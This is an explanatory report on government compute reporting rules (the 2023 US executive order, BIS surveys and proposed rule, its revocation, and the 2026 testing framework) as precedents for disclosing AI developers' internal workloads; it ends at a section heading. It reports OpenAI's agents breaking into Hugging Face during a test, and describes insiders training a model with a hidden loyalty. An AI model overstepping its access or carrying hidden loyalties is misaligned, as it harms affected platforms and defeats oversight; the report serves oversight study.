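# Government Compute Reporting Rules as Precedents for Disclosing Internal AI Workloads

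## What are internal AI workloads, and how is computing power counted?

Compute reporting rules require companies that develop artificial intelligence to tell a government how much computing power they use. The United States introduced such a rule by executive order in 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has one in its AI Act, which regulators have been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Both regimes deal mainly with training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps that chips perform to train a model. Some researchers now want developers to also account for computing work that stays inside the company, and the two regimes are natural precedents for this.

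### What a developer's chips do

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, and it may own or rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Engineers connect the chips with a fast network to form a computing cluster, so that thousands of them can work on one job. The best-known kind of job is the training run, a continuous job in which a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A long first run on trillions of words of text produces a general model. Later runs, which also count as training, fine-tune that model or an older one for particular skills. Fine-tuning can use a sizeable part of the total compute budget, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built to reason step by step, where it used about 20%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European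 Commission's research centre.

Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. Running a finished model, called inference, also uses chips. Some inference serves customers, and some serves the company's own staff, who use the newest models to write code, test other models and do AI research.

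An internal workload is any job on a developer's computers that does not serve outside customers, whether it trains a model or runs one. Everything just described is internal except answering customers. Training a model is internal even if the public will later use that model.

The related term "internal deployment" is less settled. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reserves it for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also sold outside it. They define the term by task instead, counting any model that staff use for AI research, training data, evaluations or the upkeep of core infrastructure. If a developer's engineers work mostly with a model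 that customers can also buy, Apollo's definition would leave most of their use out of a report, although the computing power used is the same under either definition.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The sample is only three companies, and these shares of spending understate final runs' share of operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so get fewer operations per dollar. Even so, a figure for final training runs alone would probably miss most of what a developer does with its research chips.

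Paying customers may use less of an AI company's computing power than its own research and development does. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and $2.7 billion on running models for paying users. Spending is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

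Researchers who want internal workloads disclosed worry partly about misuse by insiders. A developer's newest model is often available inside the company for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside Anthropic at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Insiders may also have versions without the safety filters on public models. An executive or a small group could use such a model for their own ends, and Apollo Research thinks it plausible that, in a company without internal checks, those ends could include a coup against a government. They could also train a model with a hidden loyalty, one that behaves normally for everybody else while favouring the people who trained it. Their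 colleagues might not notice either scheme, and outsiders are even less likely to, because most legal duties begin when a company releases a system, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. But both schemes need chips, so a complete record of how those chips were used should contain some trace of them.

### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, a developer records the jobs its chips ran, and someone compares the total computation those jobs used with what the chips could have done in the same period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for treaties between states that do not trust each other. A developer's records may misdescribe some jobs or omit others, and the comparison addresses the omissions. If the recorded jobs used nearly all of the chips' capacity, the chips could not also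 have run a large undeclared job.

This lets a developer prove that it has not done something, which is otherwise hard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to show it has not trained a model above a certain size. The company would show that none of its jobs contributed to such a model, and that the jobs together add up to the full capacity of its data centres.

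Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, which provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer declares 45 million for a training run, 15 million for customers, and 9 million for experiments and staff use, for a total of 69 million. The other 3 million, about 4% of the month's capacity, may be idle time and broken machines, or may be a job that somebody left off the list. A checker can't tell which from the accounts alone. The accounts also cover only the clusters the checker knows about, and they still balance if a job is falsely labeled. An insider could enter a private project as "evaluation" without leaving a gap, so the labels need a separate check.

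The phrase has a second meaning in the literature. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use it to mean deciding which work belongs in the total for one model. They would include discarded trial runs and any larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from, and would have developers file an itemised report explaining what they left out. Their method starts from a finished model and adds up the work behind it, while the one Baker and colleagues propose starts from the chips, so only the second can include a job that led to no declared model.

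### Two ways to measure training compute

Computing jobs can be compared by the number of operations they use. An operation, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation), is one arithmetic step by a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to calculate a total, and the European Commission (2025) describes a similar pair in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

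One method works from the size of the model and of its training data. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, it must then work backwards to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or four operations. Together that makes six:

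training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

These round numbers are close to a real case. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that part. When training has several phases, the total is the sum of the computing power used in each.

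The other method works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for large runs when Erben and colleagues wrote, has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about double that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. It never comes near 100% in training, because chips have to wait for data to arrive from memory and for other calculations to finish. Training a language model typically achieves between 20% and 60%. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation across all kinds of work ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

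With 16,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. It reaches the same 3.6 × 10^25 in about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. (Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama model.)

A developer can apply the size formula before training starts, but it has to reveal the model's design and the amount of data, which it may regard as trade secrets. The hardware formula needs less sensitive facts and works with any training technique, but it cannot separate two jobs that share the same chips, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what each job was for. Erben and colleagues report that where both methods are possible, their results usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell a huge run from a middling one, though it is harder to say how far a regulator can rely on a developer's own inputs.

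### What fits inside one cluster

If each of the 100,000 chips in the accounting example has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster's peak is 10^20. Clusters of this size have existed since July 2024, when the developer xAI reached 100,000 H100s at its site in Memphis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that collected the American reports, proposed the same speed as the reporting threshold for clusters, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

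At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The table shows how long it takes to run jobs of three sizes at that rate and, for comparison, at a lower and a higher utilisation. The largest job matches the American threshold for reporting a model, and the middle one matches the European threshold.

| Size of job (operations) | At 20% utilisation | At 40% utilisation | At 60% utilisation |
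|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 58 days | 29 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 | 5.8 days | 2.9 days | 1.9 days |
| 10^24 | 14 hours | 7 hours | 4.6 hours |

A job of 10^26 operations occupies the whole cluster for about a month, while a job of 10^24 operations fits into one night. Many people in the company would know about the longer job, if only because they could not use the machines.

Even so, by the size formula, 10^24 operations would train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion further tokens. Running a model takes less computation than training it, because it needs only two operations per parameter for each token and no backward pass, so the same 10^24 operations would let that model process more than a trillion tokens. This would take longer than seven hours, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when running models than when training them. Running a model doesn't add to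 a training total if its output is never used to train a model. Somebody who misuses an existing model can therefore use a great deal of computing power without raising the training total that the thresholds measure.

In a year the cluster performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a dozen jobs of 10^26 or more than a thousand of 10^24. One overnight job is less than 0.1% of the year's work. The 3 million chip-hours missing from the example ledger come to about 4.3 × 10^24 operations at this rate, so four such jobs could go unrecorded in a month when 96% of capacity is accounted for. Baker and colleagues aimed their methods at the much larger case of thousands of chips used over several months. Comparing totals is probably too coarse to detect the work of a few insiders unless the records also show who ran each job and why.

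As a modest step, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the share of their internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, averaged over a month and measured in operations, chip-hours or tokens. This would show whether computing power was shifting towards those models, without identifying who ran any particular job.

Governments wrote the existing rules to find dangerous models rather than to catch dishonest insiders. BIS proposed its reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) to learn whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what foreign adversaries or non-state actors might do with them. The European Commission says the extra duties on the most advanced models address systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and safety and loss of control over the model.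 Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. The rules' value as precedents for disclosing internal workloads is therefore an inference to be tested against what they required.

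## What did the 2023 US order require companies to report?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Executive orders instruct federal agencies, so this one imposed reporting duties on companies indirectly. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government.

### Models, weights, tests and clusters

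Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, works in many contexts, and is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its public version had safeguards against such uses.

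The developer had to report, on an ongoing basis, any current or planned work to train or produce such a model, and the physical and digital security protecting the training process. It also had to report who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the trained parameters; anyone who copies them has the model) and how it protected them. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and any steps it had taken to make the model safer.

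The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Section 4.2 did not expressly require companies to run such tests.

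The order required less information about computing clusters. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied even if the owner was not training a model, so a cloud company that only rented out its chips would have had to report too.

The order required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions under which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set interim conditions until it did. Under the interim conditions, companies had to report a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The example cluster of 100,000 chips, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes.

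Companies had to report a computing cluster if its machines were in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations, so a cluster of about 50,000 H100 chips would meet the threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit.

Together these reports would have given the government the capacity of the largest clusters and a description of the largest training jobs. Compute accounting needs both, along with a list of everything else the clusters did, which the order did not require.

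### A Korean War law as the legal basis

A federal agency can usually regulate companies only where Congress has authorised it to, and the White House relied on the Defense Production Act for that authority. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that American industry could supply the country's defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The power expressly covers collecting information for studies of whether industry can support the national defence, a term Congress has since broadened to include energy, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure.

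Using this power was practical because earlier presidents' delegations had already given it to BIS, which regularly uses it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under a paperwork approval it already held for those surveys. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that BIS had surveyed the artificial intelligence industry once before, in 1994.

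Most of those surveys collected data on an industry only once. Continuous reporting by AI developers was new, and critics called it an abuse of an emergency law. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, argued that AI was not an emergency, that the reports would put trade secrets at risk, and that BIS should withdraw its proposed rule. President George H. W. Bush had also objected to this power when he signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, saying that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses.

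Bullock thought the critics' political complaint was fair but their legal argument was weak. Nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He also thought that probably only a company required to report could sue, and no leading developer had objected to the basic idea. His reading of the statute is persuasive, though no judge had ruled on it.

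The choice of law also affected what BIS could ask, because it had to connect each piece of information to national defence. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve how their equipment moved and aimed, and that makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, so that it could decide whether to stimulate the development of more. It wanted test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could kill people.

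### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent its first questions on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The mandatory survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share "vital information", especially safety-test results, and to report large clusters. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said the purpose was "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", as quoted in the law firm Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). He did not address the months when a model is used only inside the company, except as time for testing.

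Officials later said very little about what companies reported. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that companies had told the Commerce Department their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and which large clusters they had that could train such models. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) used almost the same words. Neither document named a company, gave the number that had reported, or described anything the government had learned.

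BIS said little publicly about the survey partly because Section 705 forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. But BIS did not appear to use the survey even where it might have done so without naming companies. In September 2024 it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a wide range given that it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It cited Epoch AI's public list of large models for its statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS may have known much more than it published, but the public record of the survey contains almost no evidence that such reports help a government.

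A few of the survey's questions can be inferred from complaints about them. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wrote that a fixed set of benchmark scores was an imperfect and gameable measure of a model's abilities. It also thought the survey put too much weight on whether a company would "pause" development and reflected a misunderstanding of outside evaluators, who advise on risks but do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. So the survey seems to have covered much more than computing power, including how companies made safety decisions.

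### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran the survey once. Under its existing regulations, nobody had to report until BIS issued a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* explains. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposal to make the reports automatic and quarterly. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the BIS press release for the proposal, called the January exercise a "pilot survey".

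A company, or any other person or organisation under US jurisdiction, would have had to notify BIS by email if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or obtaining a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, BIS would send it back as many times as necessary, and the company had 14 days to correct it each time. Follow-up questions to clarify an answer had a seven-day deadline, which BIS could extend.

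Suppose a developer decides in May to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 December. Its 15 July notice must include the run because it covers plans through 15 January. If BIS sends questions on 1 August, the answers are due by the end of that month, and BIS would have them before October even after one round of corrections. If the developer doesn't decide on the run until 16 July and starts it a week later, the first notice is due on 15 October. The example cluster would finish the run in about 58 days, before that notice was due. In either case, the proposal gave BIS no power to stop or delay the run.

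BIS's questions had to cover training plans, weights and red-team results, as in the order. The proposal added other information about safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS presented this addition as one of the order's requirements, although the order's own list does not include it. BIS could also ask about other topics, because the proposal said the questions "may not be limited to" those listed. Bullock describes the resulting power as extremely broad and flexible, and companies that failed to comply could have faced civil and criminal penalties. BIS could have asked about internal workloads without writing a new rule, if it saw a link to national security. But it could have sent questions only to companies that had crossed a threshold.

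A company that no longer had any reportable activities had to send BIS a notice of "no applicable activities" on each of the next seven quarterly dates. It could then stop until it had something new to report. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act. It estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, an average of 333 hours each, or about 83 hours per quarter.

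### What BIS changed in the thresholds

The proposal kept the order's headline figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but altered what they applied to.

| | Interim conditions in the order | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations to train the model | Left for a separate survey |
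| Site of the cluster | One data centre | No condition |
| Speed of the cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Peak speed of the cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| When the owner reports a cluster | On acquiring, developing or possessing it | On acquiring, developing or coming into possession of it |

The faster network requirement would have excluded clusters with slower connections, while dropping the single-site condition would have included clusters spread over several buildings or cities. The phrase "without sparsity" excluded multiplications by zero that a chip can skip, which are often counted to inflate its advertised speed. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so that companies would count operations the same way.

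The most awkward change in the BIS proposal was applying the threshold to each training run instead of to the model's total. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on a model's first long run and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning it later, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above the order's threshold, but neither run would reach 10^26 alone. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", including fine-tuning, so the two runs could perhaps count as one process, but the proposal did not settle this. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have had a reason to split up its training, and the last part is often what gives a model its special skills.

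In another respect the new test was wider than the old one, because it applied to a run of that size on any AI model. A company therefore could not avoid giving the first notice by arguing that its model was not dangerous enough to be "dual-use".

The last row of the table shows that the order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the proposal's text covered acquiring one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked BIS to say whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. Compute accounting needs capacity figures for every period because developers add chips and retire old ones, so a single report at the start would not have been enough.

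### What the commenters wanted

Most of the public comments from industry accepted that there would be reports and argued about the details, most often how frequent the reports should be. BIS had chosen quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule companies could plan around. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and SIIA was willing to accept two a year. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for two a year, with more time to answer questions. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, proposed giving companies 60 days to answer instead of 30.

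All three associations thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours was far too low. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need lawyers as well as people from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand. The associations are probably right, but even ten times as many hours would be less than two people's full-time work at a company that spends billions of dollars a year on chips. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* made the same comparison and called the costs minimal.

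The worries about secrecy were better founded, because BIS proposed to receive some of the industry's most valuable secrets by email. SIIA warned that sending an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another gives no protection once an intruder can read the inbox. It wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated system and to clarify whether it could be obtained through freedom-of-information requests. CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from such requests. OpenAI, also according to Bullock, wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Such a limit would protect a company's secrets but make it harder for BIS to follow up on anything unusual.

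CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report. CCIA and SIIA both wanted a common method for counting operations and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's, whose members are the leading developers. If each company counts in its own way, two could do the same work and only one would have to report it.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to any threshold based on counting operations. She wanted thresholds based on performance, because a smaller, better model may be more dangerous than a large one. She also doubted that open-source projects, with many informal contributors, could say who "owns" a model's weights. Her point about risk is sound, but BIS wanted notice up to six months before a run, when a developer can estimate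 the operations but has no model to test. The Center for AI Policy supported computing power as an interim threshold that BIS would revise.

Other commenters wanted BIS to ask for more. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, proposed that developers report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week of finding them. It also proposed that they submit the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide the rare result that matters most.

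Two of his other proposals come closer to covering internal workloads. One was a register of large collections of chips, with chipmakers reporting big sales and data centres reporting the chips they hold. The other was for developers to report which hardware had performed each large run. BIS could then have compared a developer's reports with those of its suppliers and seen which capacity a declared run had used.

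Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for employees to report directly to BIS, in case their company's report was misleading or left out what they had found. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise asked for a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. These proposals were the best suited to catching a dishonest insider, because the company's official report is handled by its managers, who may be the people misusing the chips.

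### The separate plan for cloud companies

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have to state at least who the customer was and that the training run existed. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to report such customers to the American provider, which would pass the report to Commerce.

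Until Commerce set its own test, this duty covered a model only if it needed more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster that met the order's interim conditions. Under the domestic duty, a large model or a large cluster was enough by itself.

The legal basis was different too. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter to Congress, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The emergency was the one President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The act suited a rule about foreign customers, but it offered no obvious way to make a cloud company report on an American developer. Nor could a cloud company report on a developer that trained on its own chips.

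Commerce published the proposed cloud rule on 29 January 2024. It combined the AI reports with a broader requirement that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. SIIA (2024) argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what online services may disclose about their customers. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, urged BIS to proceed with only the identity checks for the time being, and to explain more clearly which risks the monitoring of AI training was meant to address.

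The cloud rule and the quarterly reporting rule were both still proposals when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so the January 2024 survey remained the only reporting exercise BIS had announced under the order.

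## How did the US reporting duty end, and what has followed it?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148. That order cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and gave no separate reason for ending the one on AI. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify whatever might conflict with a new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures on advanced models, but the order called for a review and left in place any measures that fitted the new policy.

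### What the revocation ended

Section 4.2 of the Biden order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports, so the department no longer had to do so once the order was revoked. The companies' duty to report came from the survey that BIS sent them under the Defense Production Act. Those that had answered in 2024 did not have to report again until BIS asked. Trump left in place both the Act and the older presidential order that lets BIS use it, so BIS could still survey AI developers if a later president or secretary wanted it to.

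The proposed rule on quarterly reports had never been binding. Revoking the order removed the instruction that BIS was carrying out, but it did not withdraw or finalize the proposal, because an agency has to do that itself. Officials also had to review the proposal under Executive Order 14179.

Neither of Trump's orders mentioned the answers companies had already given. Cancelling the instruction to collect information doesn't require an agency to return or destroy what it has collected. The ban on publishing the answers comes from section 705 of the Act, so it still applied after the order was revoked. The revocation stopped a plan for regular reports, but the government kept the results of a single survey.

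### The objections and the replies

In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had said the order hindered innovation and promised to repeal it. Critics also argued that Biden had stretched a law about defence supplies to cover AI oversight, and that Congress had never authorised such oversight.

The first complaint depends on what counts as studying an industry's ability to support national defence. Counting large clusters and advanced models fits fairly well, because the armed forces may need both. Asking whether a commercial chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen fits less easily. Defenders such as Bullock could answer that Congress and earlier presidents had already extended the Act well beyond weapons. A duty to report internal workloads would also fit only partly. A developer's total computing capacity is a fact about industry, while recording which executive ran which job is closer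 to supervising a company's management.

The complaint about Congress had some support in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic and political significance. But a court would probably not have treated a reporting duty on a handful of companies as such a question. Section 705 expressly allows the government to demand information, and a company that answered BIS's questions remained free to train whatever it liked. The objection would have become much stronger if BIS had gone on to set safety standards under the same power.

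Trump repeated the complaint about innovation in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, opens by crediting his administration with growth achieved by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. The complaint is a weak criticism of the reporting duty in particular, because the duty gave the government no way to delay a model and the main trade associations had mostly accepted that there would be reports.

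A First Amendment objection may matter more in future. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers "to disclose or report information" (Federal Register, 2025). Developers could raise the same objection to a new federal duty, though it would probably be weaker against confidential reports to an agency than against statements companies must publish.

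### Would a regulation or a statute have lasted longer?

The reporting duty rested on an executive order, so the president was able to end it in a day with a signature. A finished regulation would have taken longer to remove, because the Defense Production Act normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, and BIS would have had to go through that process again to repeal it.

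The reporting rule proposed by BIS might not have survived even if the agency had finalized it. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel regulations issued in the last months of the previous one by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature. Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024, so any final rule would have fallen within that period. Cancellation would also have barred BIS from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law from Congress, leaving supporters of reporting worse off than the revocation did.

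BIS could have abandoned the reporting rule even without Congress, as it did with its AI diffusion rule. That rule, issued in January 2025, restricted exports of AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

A statute is harder to remove, because repeal has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. But an administration that dislikes a statute can decline to enforce it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the duty against American companies and then exempted them by regulation. The same could have happened to a compute reporting statute, particularly if it let the agency grant exemptions. The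 main advantage of a statute would have been that a later administration could revive the reports without starting again.

The duty ended because of political opposition, and it ended quickly because it was not set by statute. A statute would have made the reports more likely to continue, unless the only agency entitled to receive them was not interested in reading them.

### Executive Order 14409: a look at the model before release

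The administration became more cautious in 2026 as models grew better at hacking, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but told Newsday that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". The new arrangement resembles the old one more in purpose than in method.

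The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide how well a model must perform to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days of access, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences or approvals for new models.

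Omaar had urged BIS to select models this way, by what they can do. Unlike a compute threshold, this approach gives no early warning before training starts. Because the tests are classified, a developer may also need the government to tell it whether its model is covered.

The order provides for much less disclosure about internal workloads than its predecessor did, and it doesn't cover training plans, operation counts or lists of clusters. Its 30-day period runs up to a release, so the government might never expect to see a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. A developer could volunteer such a model under the provision on models under development, but an executive who wanted to hide something would not do so.

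The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also says participants are likely to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. The government might therefore learn some of the information that the 2023 order required companies to report, but only from companies that agreed to take part.

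### Who takes part, and how voluntary it is

Officials said on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete, and the next day they went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They kept the document secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the meetings.

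According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework defines neither condition clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more relevant to the public, but a company's staff may have used a model for weeks or months before the government sees it.

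Under the framework, the model has to stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. The Axios account doesn't make clear whether these employees work for the government or the developer. If they work for the developer, the framework would restrict internal use for a month and create a record of that use, but not of the computing power involved.

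Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed on 9 September that the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. The omission stood out because, during a recent test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

No company has a legal duty to join. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models for government review and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Forlini (2026) noted in *Fortune* that companies attending the August meeting could still choose whether to participate.

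The government does have ways to press companies that refuse. In mid-June, BIS used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both events and quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who called the arrangement a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The evidence from June supports her. But officials can apply this kind of pressure only to models they already know about, and regular reports are meant to tell them about the others.

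### The September accord and the task force

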